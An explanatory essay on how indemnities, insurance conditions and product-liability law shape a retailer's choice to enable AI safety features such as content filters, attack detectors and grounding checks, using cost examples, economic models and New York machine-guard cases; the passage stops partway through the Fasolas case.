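# How liability rules affect which AI safety features businesses switch on

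## Who chooses the safety settings, and who pays when something goes wrong

Most businesses that put artificial intelligence into their products rent it from providers such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. These providers run large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to text. A business that builds a rented model into its own product or operations is called a deployer. The provider also offers safety features, including filters for harmful text, detectors for attempts to manipulate the model, logs, and checks for copied material. The deployer decides whether to run many of these features and bears most of the cost of running them.

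Several rules now tie a deployer's legal protection to the safety settings it chooses. A provider may promise to cover a copyright claim only if the deployer kept a particular filter on, and an insurer may pay only if the policyholder took stated precautions. In theory, businesses will switch on more safety features when their protection depends on it.

An online household goods retailer might want an assistant on its website to answer questions about orders, returns and products. It would rent a model, write instructions for it, connect it to the returns policy and the catalogue, and put a chat window on every page, where customers would see only the retailer's name.

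### What the provider fixes and what the retailer sets

The retailer cannot change some protections. The provider trained the model, including any tendency it has to refuse dangerous requests. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters against child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information as "non-configurable", and Google's developer guide, *Safety settings*, describes a class of core harms that the service always blocks. Microsoft also monitors for use that seems to break its terms, according to its *Content filtering overview*.

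Other protections can be adjusted only within limits. Microsoft describes all its default safety policies as configurable, and the retailer can choose how severe a passage about violence, hate, sex or self-harm must be before the filter blocks it. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, however, turning those filters off requires approval. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new ones, so a retailer signing up today generally cannot turn the filters off.

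The remaining choices belong to the retailer, though what each provider switches on at the start varies a good deal.

Content filters are separate models that score text and block whatever scores above a threshold. Google Cloud scores each passage for how likely it is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be, since a passage can score high on one scale and low on the other. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, every filter is optional. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service checks the customer's question, then the model's answer, and replaces a blocked answer with a message the business wrote in advance.

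**Attack detectors** look for attempts to override the retailer's instructions. In a direct attack, or jailbreak, a customer might tell the assistant to play a store manager who approves every refund. In an indirect attack, a third party hides instructions in a document that the assistant will read, such as a product review. Microsoft has a separate switch for each type, so a retailer can have protection against direct attacks but not indirect ones.

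Copied-material checks compare the model's output with an index of known text or code. Microsoft's text check covers only recipes, song lyrics, news and selected web content (in practice, one medical website). A product description copied from a rival shop fits none of these categories. Microsoft's code index stops at April 6, 2023. Google instead has the model cite a web page when it quotes from the page at length. For code, the citation may name a licence, and the customer is responsible for complying with it.

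**Grounding checks** test whether an answer agrees with its source documents, here the returns policy and the catalogue. This may well be the most useful check for a shop assistant, because a filter for hate or violence would not catch a wrong statement about refunds.

**Logging** records what customers asked and what the assistant answered. It is off by default at Amazon, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Once the retailer turns it on, each entry includes the full question and answer, the time, the model and the account that made the request. The entries go into storage that the retailer sets up.

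**Human approval** means an employee confirms an action before it takes effect. The retailer usually has to build this step into its own process, for example by letting the assistant draft refunds above $100 but not issue them.

A safety feature does not cover every answer, even when it is switched on. If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered, and the retailer finds out only if its software checks the response for an error message. Every feature leaves some risk even while it is running, which is called residual risk.

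### What the features cost

Fees are the easiest cost to measure, and they are small. AWS's price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, covers almost exactly this case, a customer support chatbot that handles 1,000 questions an hour with a content filter and a filter for forbidden topics. Amazon bills in units of up to 1,000 characters. A 200-character question is one unit and a 1,500-character answer is two, so 1,000 questions and their answers make 3,000 units an hour. Each filter costs $0.15 per 1,000 units, so the two together cost $0.90 an hour, or less than a tenth of a cent per question. A grounding check costs $0.10 per 1,000 units, but the bill also counts the source document. If that document were a 3,000-character returns policy, the check would add about $0.50 an hour.

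AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced price cuts of 80% for content filters and 85% for forbidden topics, which implies that filtering for the same chatbot would previously have cost about $5.25 an hour. Google charges nothing for its jailbreak detector. Fees alone seem unlikely to keep many retailers from using these filters.

Delay is a more plausible reason. A filter has to read the question before the model starts, and often the answer before the customer sees it. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a paper on fast filters, puts the usual limit for a live service at under 50 milliseconds. Some tools need more time because they send the text to a second language model for judgment. Google Cloud lists added cost and latency as the drawbacks of that method. Microsoft's *Performance and latency* says that for some lower-risk uses, disabling the content filters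 to gain speed "might be worth exploring".

Filters also turn away some customers by mistake. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on filtering encrypted prompts, reports that the widely used filter Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. At that rate, a shop that received 1,000 harmless questions an hour would block about 18 of them. The true figure for a shop is probably lower, because more than half of the prompts came from a test built to provoke mistaken refusals, and ordinary customer questions, such as those about a late parcel, rarely sound dangerous.

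A retailer that sells knives, drain cleaner or painkillers will get innocent questions full of alarming words, and filters handle these badly. *COGNIT-Guard* describes a filter that was not tuned for legal questions and flagged 85 of 238 legitimate ones. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested four filters on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical ones. Three caught about 98% of the harmful queries and wrongly blocked between 3.8% and 7.4% of the harmless ones. The fourth wrongly blocked only 0.2% but caught just 46% of the harmful queries. A retailer choosing among these filters would have to accept either more blocked harmless questions or more missed harmful ones.

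Human approval costs more than any filter. If a business handles 1,000 conversations an hour, each with one question, and one in twenty needs a two-minute decision from an employee, those decisions take 100 minutes of work every hour. That requires nearly two full-time people, while filtering the same questions costs 90 cents.

Chat logs are cheap to store, but they contain customers' addresses, complaints and sometimes medical conditions. A retailer that keeps them has to secure them, and may one day have to hand them to an opponent in a lawsuit.

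### Three kinds of loss

The retailer pays these costs every day, while the losses the features might prevent are occasional and do not all fall on the same person.

A rights holder may be the first to bear a loss. If the assistant reproduces a protected text or image, the owner can bring a copyright claim against the retailer that published it, the provider, or both.

A customer or bystander may also be harmed. For example, someone could be injured if the assistant wrongly says that two cleaning products are safe to mix. More often, the customer loses money, as when the assistant promises a refund that the shop then refuses to pay.

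Finally, the retailer can lose money even if no one sues it. Someone might manipulate the assistant into handing out discount codes, or a failure might shut down the chat on the busiest day of the year.

Each feature usually helps with only one or two of these losses. For example, the copied-text check doesn't help the person who mixed the cleaning products, nor does a violence filter help with the discount codes. So a rule that rewards the retailer for running one feature can leave the retailer just as exposed to the other losses.

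### Who answers to the injured person, and who pays in the end

Negligence and product liability are the two bodies of law that matter most when someone outside the two companies suffers a loss. Under negligence, a business is liable if it owed the injured person a duty of care and its failure to take reasonable care caused the loss. The retailer's settings can serve as evidence, because a court will want to know which precautions were available and which the retailer used. Under product liability, the manufacturer, and sometimes the seller, can be liable for harm caused by a defect in the product even if nobody was careless. How far product liability applies to software varies by country.

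Contracts then shift the loss between parties. An indemnity is a promise by one party to defend another against a claim and pay what it costs. A liability cap instead limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. Insurance is a promise to pay for certain losses in return for a premium. Indemnities and insurance policies usually have exclusions, which are kinds of claim they do not cover, and conditions of cover, which the protected party must meet to be paid.

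The contract between the retailer and the provider doesn't bind the customer, who never signed it. Suppose an injured customer wins $200,000 from the retailer. If the contract caps the provider's liability at $30,000, the retailer can recover at most that much from the provider and must pay the other $170,000 itself or claim it from an insurer. If the insurer refuses because the retailer had switched off a required safety feature, the retailer still owes the customer the full $200,000. The insurer's requirement determines which company pays, and it affects the customer only if the retailer runs out of money.

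A small Canadian case shows a company answering to its own customer for an AI system it deployed. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

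In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and said the airline was responsible for everything on its website, which included the chatbot. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never produced them. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

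The decision carries limited weight. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, which, as Business Law Today points out, is not a court. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools. The decision also offers little guidance on safety settings. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was running, and Rivers did not specify which precautions would have been enough. A grounding check is meant to catch answers that contradict the company's own policy, as this one did, but the decision leaves open whether running one would have helped the airline's defence.

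Our retailer, then, should expect to be held responsible for what its assistant tells customers, and it cannot be sure how much credit a court would give it for any particular safety feature. The result is much clearer when cover depends on a feature, because another company pays if the feature is on and the retailer pays if it is off. The retailer has to weigh that protection against the slower answers, lost customers and staff time that come with the feature. When does tying cover to a setting change what the retailer chooses?

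## When a condition of cover changes a deployer's decision

In theory, five quantities determine the retailer's choice. Suppose the feature is a filter and the loss comes from a lawsuit over something the assistant wrote.

- L is what the lawsuit would cost the retailer.
- p₀ is the chance of a lawsuit in a given year with the filter off.
- p₁ is the chance with the filter on.
- c is the filter's yearly cost, including slower answers and customers turned away by mistake.
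- q is the chance that cover pays if a lawsuit comes. It is below 1 because policies have exclusions and companies dispute claims.

Suppose L is $2 million, p₀ is 0.5%, p₁ is 0.2% and c is $8,000. These figures are invented, though $8,000 is close to the yearly cost of Amazon's two filters for a shop that handles 1,000 questions an hour, day and night.

With no cover, the retailer expects to lose p₀L, or $10,000 a year, while the filter is off. With the filter on, it expects to lose p₁L, or $4,000. The filter is worth running if the saving exceeds the cost:

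(p₀ − p₁)L > c

The saving is $6,000, so the retailer leaves the filter off.

Now suppose a provider or an insurer promises to pay for the lawsuit whatever the retailer's settings are. The retailer bears the loss only when that promise fails, which has a probability of 1 − q, and the test becomes:

(1 − q)(p₀ − p₁)L > c

If the insurer pays nine times in ten, the filter saves the retailer only $600 a year. People take less care to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for, which economists call moral hazard.

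Under conditional cover, the promise holds only while the filter is on. With the filter off, the retailer again expects to lose the full $10,000. With it on, the retailer expects to bear (1 − q)p₁L, which is $400. The difference between the two, rearranged, gives the test:

(p₀ − p₁)L + q·p₁·L > c

The first term is the loss that the filter prevents. The second is the value of the insurance cover that requires the filter and pays for lawsuits that happen despite it. At q = 0.9 the terms are $6,000 and $3,600, and the retailer switches the filter on. At q = 0.4 the cover is worth only $1,600, and the retailer leaves the filter off.

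| Type of cover | Chance that cover pays | Yearly gain from the filter | Choice at a cost of $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $6,000 | Off |
| Unconditional | 0.9 | $600 | Off |
| Only if the filter is on | 0.9 | $9,600 | On |
| Only if the filter is on | 0.4 | $7,600 | Off |

With these numbers, the condition works only if the retailer thinks cover will pay more than half the time. The filter's cost also has to be in the right range. The retailer would switch on a $500 filter in every row of the table and a $12,000 filter in none. Even if cover were certain to pay, the filter would be worth at most p₀L, or $10,000 a year, so the retailer would ignore a condition that required two full-time employees to approve refunds.

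### Useless features and unlisted ones

Suppose the filter does nothing, so the chance of a lawsuit is 0.5% whether it is on or off. The prevention term in the formula is then zero, but the cover term is 0.9 × 0.5% × $2 million, or $9,000. This exceeds the filter's $8,000 cost, so the retailer still pays for it to meet the contract's condition of cover.

The retailer also has little reason to find out whether the filter works. When cover pays nine times in ten, a perfect filter is worth $10,000 a year to the retailer and a useless one $9,000. If cover were certain to pay, the two would be worth exactly the same. Critics of insurance have seen something like this in practice. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports their complaint that insurers sometimes encourage policyholders to tick boxes to avoid liability. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, and is more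 hopeful about insurance than those critics are.)

The opposite problem arises when the contract doesn't mention a good feature. For example, a retailer with cover might already run the required filter and be considering a further check that costs $1,000 a year and cuts the remaining chance of a lawsuit from 0.2% to 0.1%. A retailer with no cover would buy the check because it would prevent $2,000 of expected loss, but the covered retailer would save only $200, so it wouldn't buy it.

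A condition can even lead the retailer to choose the less effective of two filters. Say a rival company's filter also costs $8,000 but lowers the chance of a lawsuit to 0.1%. If the contract requires the provider's own filter, the retailer loses its cover by switching to the rival's. The retailer would gain $8,000 a year from the rival's filter and $9,600 from the provider's, so it keeps the provider's, even though that doubles the chance of a lawsuit.

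### How strong the incentive should be

The standard way to judge these outcomes comes from the legal economist Steven Shavell, who in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. In his example, a $1,000 precaution lowers the chance of a $100,000 harm from 10% to 7%. It prevents $3,000 of expected harm, so the person who might cause that harm ought to take it.

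By this test the retailer should leave the $8,000 filter off, because it prevents only $6,000 of loss. Conditional cover leads the retailer to spend $2,000 a year more than the filter is worth. But that assumes L counts all the harm, and the retailer's calculation leaves out victims who never sue. If the true harm from each incident were above about $2.67 million, the filter would be worth its cost, and the condition would correct a mistake that lawsuits alone would not.

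Insurers can also limit moral hazard without overshooting, by charging less when they can see that a customer has taken a precaution. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 precaution lowers the premium for full cover by $3,000, so the customer takes it. For our retailer, a fair discount would be $5,400. Added to the $600 that the filter saves it directly, this gives the retailer a $6,000 incentive to use the filter, the same as it had without cover.

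An insurer that cannot see whether a customer takes the precaution can sell partial cover instead. If Shavell's customer insures only $60,000 of the $100,000, the precaution saves him 3% of the remaining $40,000, or $1,200, which is still more than it costs.

Shavell also discusses conditional cover, in a footnote. He notes that insurers who can check a precaution only after an accident can also give the customer a proper incentive, by refusing to pay if the customer did not take the care stipulated in the policy. The effect then depends largely on which precautions the policy stipulates. Shavell's insurers compete and charge fair prices, so one that required the $8,000 filter would lose the retailer to another that charged $5,400 more without requiring it. Competition probably puts less pressure on a provider's indemnity terms, since few businesses choose a model for its indemnity.

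Conditional cover closely resembles the negligence rule, under which an injurer who meets the courts' standard of due care is not liable. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) contrasts this with strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any harm he causes, so taking care only makes an accident less likely. For this reason, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes the incentive to take care as sharper under negligence.

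If a court treated the filter as due care, running it would save the retailer the whole $10,000, just as it would under conditional cover that always pays. But the courts in Shavell's model require only cost-justified care, so they would never require this filter, whereas a company drafting an indemnity could still make cover conditional on it.

In his 1986 paper, Shavell also expects insurers to tie cover to safety devices they can verify cheaply. Behaviour, such as how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant, is harder for them to verify. This suggests that AI insurers would favour conditions requiring a feature to be switched on, because a configuration file records the setting. It is much harder to check how carefully a business wrote its assistant's instructions or tested its answers about refunds, though that care may matter more.

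Indemnities and insurance policies don't repay every loss. Suppose the lawsuit would also cost the retailer $1 million in lost business, which neither would cover. This adds $3,000 a year to the filter's value in every row of the table, enough to make a retailer without cover run it. Trout similarly concludes from a review of economic theory that insurers have less scope to improve safety when the victims are a firm's own customers, because market pressure already gives the firm some reason to take care. But copyright owners usually aren't the retailer's customers, so a retailer that copies their work may not lose any sales.

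### Bundled conditions, empty pockets and unread terms

The formulas describe a well-informed retailer that faces one condition and can pay its debts. Real deployers differ from this retailer in several ways, most of which make conditions less effective.

Cover often depends on several conditions, and a business that misses any one of them loses all its cover. Suppose the contract requires the $8,000 filter and also a log that costs $3,000 a year and prevents no lawsuits. Together they cost $11,000 but are worth only $9,600 to the retailer, so it drops both, even though it would have run the filter if that were the only condition. A retailer that already fails one condition, perhaps because a mandatory filter blocks too many of its customers, gains no cover by meeting the rest.

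Long lists of conditions also make cover less reliable. If there are four more conditions, each with an independent 95% chance of being met on the day of an incident, the chance that all four are met is about 81%. This lowers q from 0.9 to about 0.73. The filter is then worth about $8,930, which leaves the retailer only $930 a year to spend on meeting the other four conditions.

Some deployers are judgment-proof, the term economists and lawyers use for a person or firm that cannot pay what a court orders. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 faces a liability of $100,000. That person treats it as a liability of $30,000, since he cannot lose more than he has, and so takes too little care.

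Suppose our retailer has only $500,000 in assets. The filter is then worth $1,500 a year to it without cover and $2,400 with conditional cover, both far below the $8,000 it costs. Conditional cover would make the filter worthwhile only if the retailer had at least about $1.7 million in assets. Conditions therefore have the least effect on small deployers with few assets, whose victims are also the most likely to go unpaid.

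Such firms have little reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's injurer bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium would go towards losses he would not otherwise have to pay. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem and evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

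Trout also describes a complication that the economist T. Randolph Beard identified. When a firm near bankruptcy spends money on safety, some of that money might otherwise have gone to its victims in court. Safety therefore costs the firm less, which could even lead it to take too much care. The effect is smaller when accidents are rare, so it would hardly change the decision of a retailer with a 0.5% yearly risk.

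A condition also doesn't change the decision of someone who hasn't read it. An engineer who believes the retailer has unconditional cover will calculate a gain of $600 from the filter and leave it off. The retailer then thinks it bears $1,000 a year of expected loss, when it actually bears $10,000. The condition saves the provider or insurer money without making anyone safer.

Finally, the person who chooses the setting may not be the one who pays for the loss. The head of online sales, whose bonus depends on completed orders, will notice every customer the filter turns away. A lawsuit might come years later, and the legal department would pay for it. If only a tenth of the lawsuit's cost were charged to the sales department, the filter's $9,600 gain would look like $960. The company could punish the manager afterwards, but Shavell points out that this threat is limited because employees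 generally own much less than the liability they can create. A written condition may help a little, because an auditor can show that a required filter was off far more easily than they can show that somebody raised the risk of a lawsuit by 0.3 percentage points.

Whether businesses respond to such conditions in practice is a question for evidence, most of which comes from other industries such as payment cards.

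### The provider's choices

So far the provider has only written the contract. But it also decides how safe the model is before the retailer receives it, and it may be able to prevent some losses more cheaply than the retailer can.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998) discusses this idea alongside accidents that both sides can help prevent, and many AI accidents are of that kind. Suppose 1,000 retailers could each cut their risk with an $8,000 filter, or the provider could achieve the same reduction for all of them with $100,000 of extra training. The training would cost only $100 per retailer, so a condition of cover that required every retailer to run the filter would put the burden on the wrong party. For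 some other losses, the retailer is the cheaper avoider, because only the retailer knows that it sells drain cleaner or that its assistant can issue refunds.

In two recent models, both parties can contribute to safety, and each chooses how much work to do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety work before competing for customers. In the main version of the model, only the firms pay for accidents.

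Each firm adds safety work until more would no longer raise its profits. When the provider does more, the firm does less, but the total never falls. The provider's work benefits every firm, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees, so it may invest too little even to maximise the industry's profits. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more than would maximise those profits.

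In an appendix that adds liability for the provider, Tsoy finds that safety investment stays the same if a regulator only splits the existing liability between the provider and the firms, because the provider passes its share back to the firms in higher fees. New liability makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety investment, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which discourages it. Overall, investment rises if safety work can remove most of the new cost.

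An indemnity also splits existing liability, so on this account it would change prices but not safety. That conclusion depends on the provider and each firm negotiating the fee and the firm's safety work together, as they do in the appendix. They would then agree to leave the filter off, because it costs $8,000 and saves them only $6,000 jointly. A retailer that accepts a provider's standard terms usually has no such negotiation, so a condition of cover can still change its settings.

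Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a more pessimistic result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, the provider brings a product to some level of safety and the deployer then improves it further. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two share, and each pays a cost that rises with the square of its own improvement. In the simplest case, they split the revenue equally and each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a final level of 0.50 on the model's scale.

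Suppose a regulator now requires the deployer, and only the deployer, to reach 0.49, a safety level the product already exceeds. The provider then knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 even if the provider does nothing. With revenue still split equally, the model's formulas imply that the provider should stop investing, which raises its payoff from 0.1875 to 0.245. The deployer makes all the investment and stops at exactly 0.49, so the product becomes slightly less safe and the deployer's payoff falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005.

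Laufer and colleagues find the same drop to 0.49 when the two companies can renegotiate their shares. They also prove that some weak requirement backfires under every revenue split except one that gives everything to one side. Requirements on both companies can work much better. With a floor of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the deployer, safety doubles to 1 and both earn more than without regulation.

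Tsoy finds that a floor does not backfire. In Tsoy's model, a floor below the level firms already reach has no effect, and a higher one does not reduce anyone's investment. Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their assumption of quadratic costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

The cost assumption determines what happens when the provider does less safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, an unregulated deployer adds the same 0.25 however safe the provider's model is, so a provider that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A floor removes that penalty by forcing the deployer to make up the difference. In Tsoy's paper, each extra unit of safety work costs firms the same amount, and they make up the difference even without a regulator. A weak floor therefore gives the provider no new opportunity to do less.

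The two papers also differ in the order of events. In Tsoy's paper, the provider invests before it negotiates, so a safer model can earn it a higher fee, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' paper, the companies agree on their shares before either invests. Both papers are purely theoretical, so neither can show which assumptions fit the AI industry better.

A condition of cover resembles the floor in Laufer and colleagues' model because it applies only to the deployer. But its effect on the provider depends on who wrote it. A provider that indemnifies the retailer still expects to pay $3,600 a year for lawsuits the filter doesn't prevent, so it has a reason to make the model safer. If an independent insurer wrote the condition, the insurer would bear that cost, and the provider could more easily leave safety to its customers.

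Users' liability can also change what providers build in less predictable ways. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a firm that builds an AI tool and a doctor who uses it. The tool works less well for disadvantaged patients, and the doctor is liable if it leads to the wrong treatment. As that liability rises, the doctor may overuse the tool, then underuse it, then overuse it again, because the firm redesigns the tool in response.

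### Capping liability instead of covering it

Conditional cover moves a loss to a provider or an insurer. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) instead proposes limiting what the deployer can owe. In the system it describes, the people affected by an AI agent decide, period by period, whether it may run. Their approval releases a limited amount of computing power through a signed licence, which the hardware enforces. The hardware also records which model ran, how much computing power it used, and whether it used only its permitted tools.

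The deployer posts a bond, which it forfeits if the agent causes verified harm. The bond is the most the deployer can lose while the agent stays inside the approved and recorded limits, but the deployer's liability has no cap if the agent goes outside them.

This would affect the retailer much like conditional cover. Suppose the filter helped keep its assistant within the limits, and the bond were $200,000. With the filter off, the retailer would expect to lose $10,000 a year. With the filter on, it would expect to lose 0.2% of $200,000, or $400. Switching the filter on therefore saves it $9,600 a year, the same as under conditional cover that pays nine times in ten.

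An indemnity or insurance policy that pays would cover the injured person's whole $2 million loss, while a bond would provide $200,000 and leave the victim to recover the other $1.8 million elsewhere. A contract with the provider could not impose that shortfall on the customer, so the cap would need the force of law.

Hardware records might at least reduce disputes about whether the deployer met the condition. The records cannot show whether anyone was harmed, which Chandra and colleagues leave to an audit or a court-like process. They also restrict the scheme to agents with reversible effects and a definable community of affected people, such as an agent that allocates a city's electricity, and list general-purpose consumer chatbots as a poor fit. A shop assistant has a narrower job than those chatbots, but anyone with a web browser can use it, so it would probably be a poor fit too.

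## What the law says when a safety feature is optional, off or removed

A condition of cover matters to the retailer only if someone could sue it and win. That depends on the law that applies before any contract shifts the loss to someone else, and on how a court would treat a filter that was optional, switched off or removed. Courts have had few chances to rule on AI filters, but they have ruled on machine guards and alarms for decades. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has decided cases covering most of the ways a product can end up without a working safety feature.

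### Design defects and safer alternatives

American law recognises three kinds of product defect: manufacturing mistakes, bad design and inadequate warnings. A missing filter usually raises questions about design and warnings rather than manufacturing, because the system is running as someone set it up.

In New York, a product has a defective design if its usefulness does not outweigh its danger. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019), Chief Judge DiFiore lists the factors a jury should weigh, including how likely the product is to cause injury, whether a safer design was available, whether that design would still work and sell at a reasonable price, and whether the injured person could have avoided the harm by taking care. A product fails the test if a reasonable person who knew its dangers would not have put it on sale in that condition.

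The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, puts more weight on the safer design. Under its reasonable alternative design test, a design is defective if the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

Suppose the retailer's assistant tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes injure her. Her lawyer could easily identify an alternative design, because the provider already sells one. The fees are small, but the provider would argue that filters slow answers and block some harmless questions. The customer would also have to show that the missing feature would have helped. A violence filter would probably have let the answer through, but a grounding check against the products' safety instructions might have caught it.

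It is unclear whether American courts would treat a rented model as a product. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied how mock jurors assign blame for AI accidents, note that no US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products. The New York cases therefore apply to AI disputes only by analogy.

### When the buyer defeats the safety feature

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a plastic moulding machine crushed his hand in October 1971. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had fitted the machine with a safety gate and switches that stopped it from running while the gate was open. But Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which it couldn't do with the gate closed. The company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window to let the beads out, and Robinson's hand went through this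 hole into the machine.

A jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice and the rest on Plastic Jewel. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, Chief Judge Cooke (1980) reversed the verdict and dismissed the case. He wrote that a manufacturer must sell a product that is safe at the time of sale, but is not liable when a third party later destroys a key safety feature. It made no difference that Reed-Prentice knew about the holes. Its representatives had seen them in other machines at the factory, and the company had complained to Plastic Jewel in writing while refusing to change its own design.

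Judge Fuchsberg dissented. An expert had described two simple changes that would have let Plastic Jewel make its beads safely, one costing $200 and the other $400 to $500, on a machine that sold for $28,000. Reed-Prentice may well have been the cheapest cost avoider in Calabresi's sense, but the majority's rule gave it no reason to make either change.

The same rule would protect an AI provider if a deployer tampered with a safeguard that the provider meant to be permanent, for example by downloading a model and retraining it until it stopped refusing dangerous requests.

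In New York, an injured person can still recover damages if the manufacturer purposely built the product to work without the safety feature. Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) repeats this exception in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, and the court had applied it in 1986. A provider that puts an off switch in a settings menu seems to fall within this exception, so it probably could not rely on *Robinson* when a customer used the switch. The injured person would still have to prove that the design, including the switch, was not reasonably safe.

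*Hoover* concerned a tractor-driven digger for fence posts, which had a plastic shield over part of its spinning shaft. The farmer who owned it dug between 1,000 and 2,000 holes a year, and the shield sometimes hit the ground. After about four years he took off what was left of the shield. He did not buy a $40 replacement, because it was "only going to get bent up, broke up, and tore off again". He later lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter lost an arm when her jacket caught in the shaft.

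The jury awarded about $8.8 million. It put 35% of the fault on the distributor, 30% on the manufacturer, 30% on the farmer, and the rest on the dealer and the stepfather. The Court of Appeals upheld the verdict because the jury had evidence that the shield was badly designed. If a safety feature fails under foreseeable use, its removal does not automatically protect the company that sold it.

A pharmacy might switch off a filter because it keeps blocking innocent questions about painkillers. If someone were then harmed, they could cite *Hoover* to argue that the provider had designed the filter badly. But the farmer's shield no longer protected anyone when he removed it, whereas an overcautious filter still catches harmful answers. The pharmacy looks more like Plastic Jewel, whose gate worked well but got in the way of the beads.

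### When the seller still has to warn

Luis Liriano lost his hand and forearm in a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. The grinder carried no warning against using it without the guard, according to Pfotenhauer's case summary, *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*. A federal appeals court asked New York's judges whether a manufacturer with a complete defence under *Robinson* to a design claim could still be liable for failing to warn.

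In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about the dangers of altering its product. Manufacturers have a duty to warn of dangers from foreseeable uses, including unintended ones. The court found that the reasons for not requiring manufacturers to design against every later alteration were weaker or absent for a duty to warn. It left the federal court to decide whether Hobart, which made the grinder, was liable on the facts.

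The federal court then ruled that Liriano could sue even if the danger of putting a hand in a meat grinder was obvious. Calabresi, by then a judge, wrote the ruling and reasoned that a warning can not only point out a danger but also tell a worker that a guard exists and that he should ask for one. *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, a law review article by Bowbeer and Killoran, criticises the ruling. The jury had put 95% of the liability on the employer and 5% on Hobart, and it assigned a third of the total responsibility to Liriano himself.

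An AI provider could add a warning at almost no expense, since one sentence beside the switch could explain what the filter catches and what happens without it. Some existing documentation might count against the provider. For example, a plaintiff's lawyer could cite Microsoft's suggestion to disable content filters for speed in some lower-risk uses.

The provider's warning would also reach only the retailer's engineers. The customer who mixes the cleaning products has never seen the settings page and may not know that the provider exists, so only the retailer can warn her.

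### When the seller offers the feature as an extra

*Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, concerned a safety feature that the buyer had declined. In 1988, Thomas Built Buses sold ten school buses to the Huntington Coach Corporation, which turned down an optional alarm that would sound whenever a bus reversed. That September, a colleague reversing one of the buses hit and severely injured Concetta Scarangella, a Huntington driver. She argued that the alarm should have been standard because a bus driver always has a large blind spot when reversing.

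Huntington's president, Kevin Clifford, had more than 30 years in the business and knew about the alarm. He declined it because "it screams" and the company parked its buses in a residential neighbourhood where people were already complaining about noise. He told drivers to be careful and to sound the ordinary horn before reversing.

The court ruled for Thomas Built. Under its test, a product is not defective for lacking an optional safety feature if three conditions hold:

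1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly and is actually aware that the feature is available.
2. The product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature in some normal circumstances of use.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the feature in its own intended use.

If all three hold, the buyer is better placed than the manufacturer to judge the risk, and the buyer's "well-considered decision" excuses the manufacturer. This is true even if the buyer's own precautions fail; Scarangella, for example, testified that she never heard a horn.

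A seller that offers a safety feature as an option can still face a design claim if the buyer did not know the feature was available. New York Appellate Digest (2021) reports a case in which a truck reversed over a worker whose employer had not bought a back-up alarm. The employer testified that he did not know he could have bought one, and the appeal court let the design claim against the sellers go ahead.

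The third condition was at issue in *Fasolas*. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader with an open cab, and a tree entered the cab and crushed him. The manufacturer, Bobcat, sold an optional door kit for $800 to $1,000, but the rental company had bought the loader without it for about $22,000. A jury awarded $1 million and assigned half the fault to the rental company and a quarter to each of two Bobcat companies.

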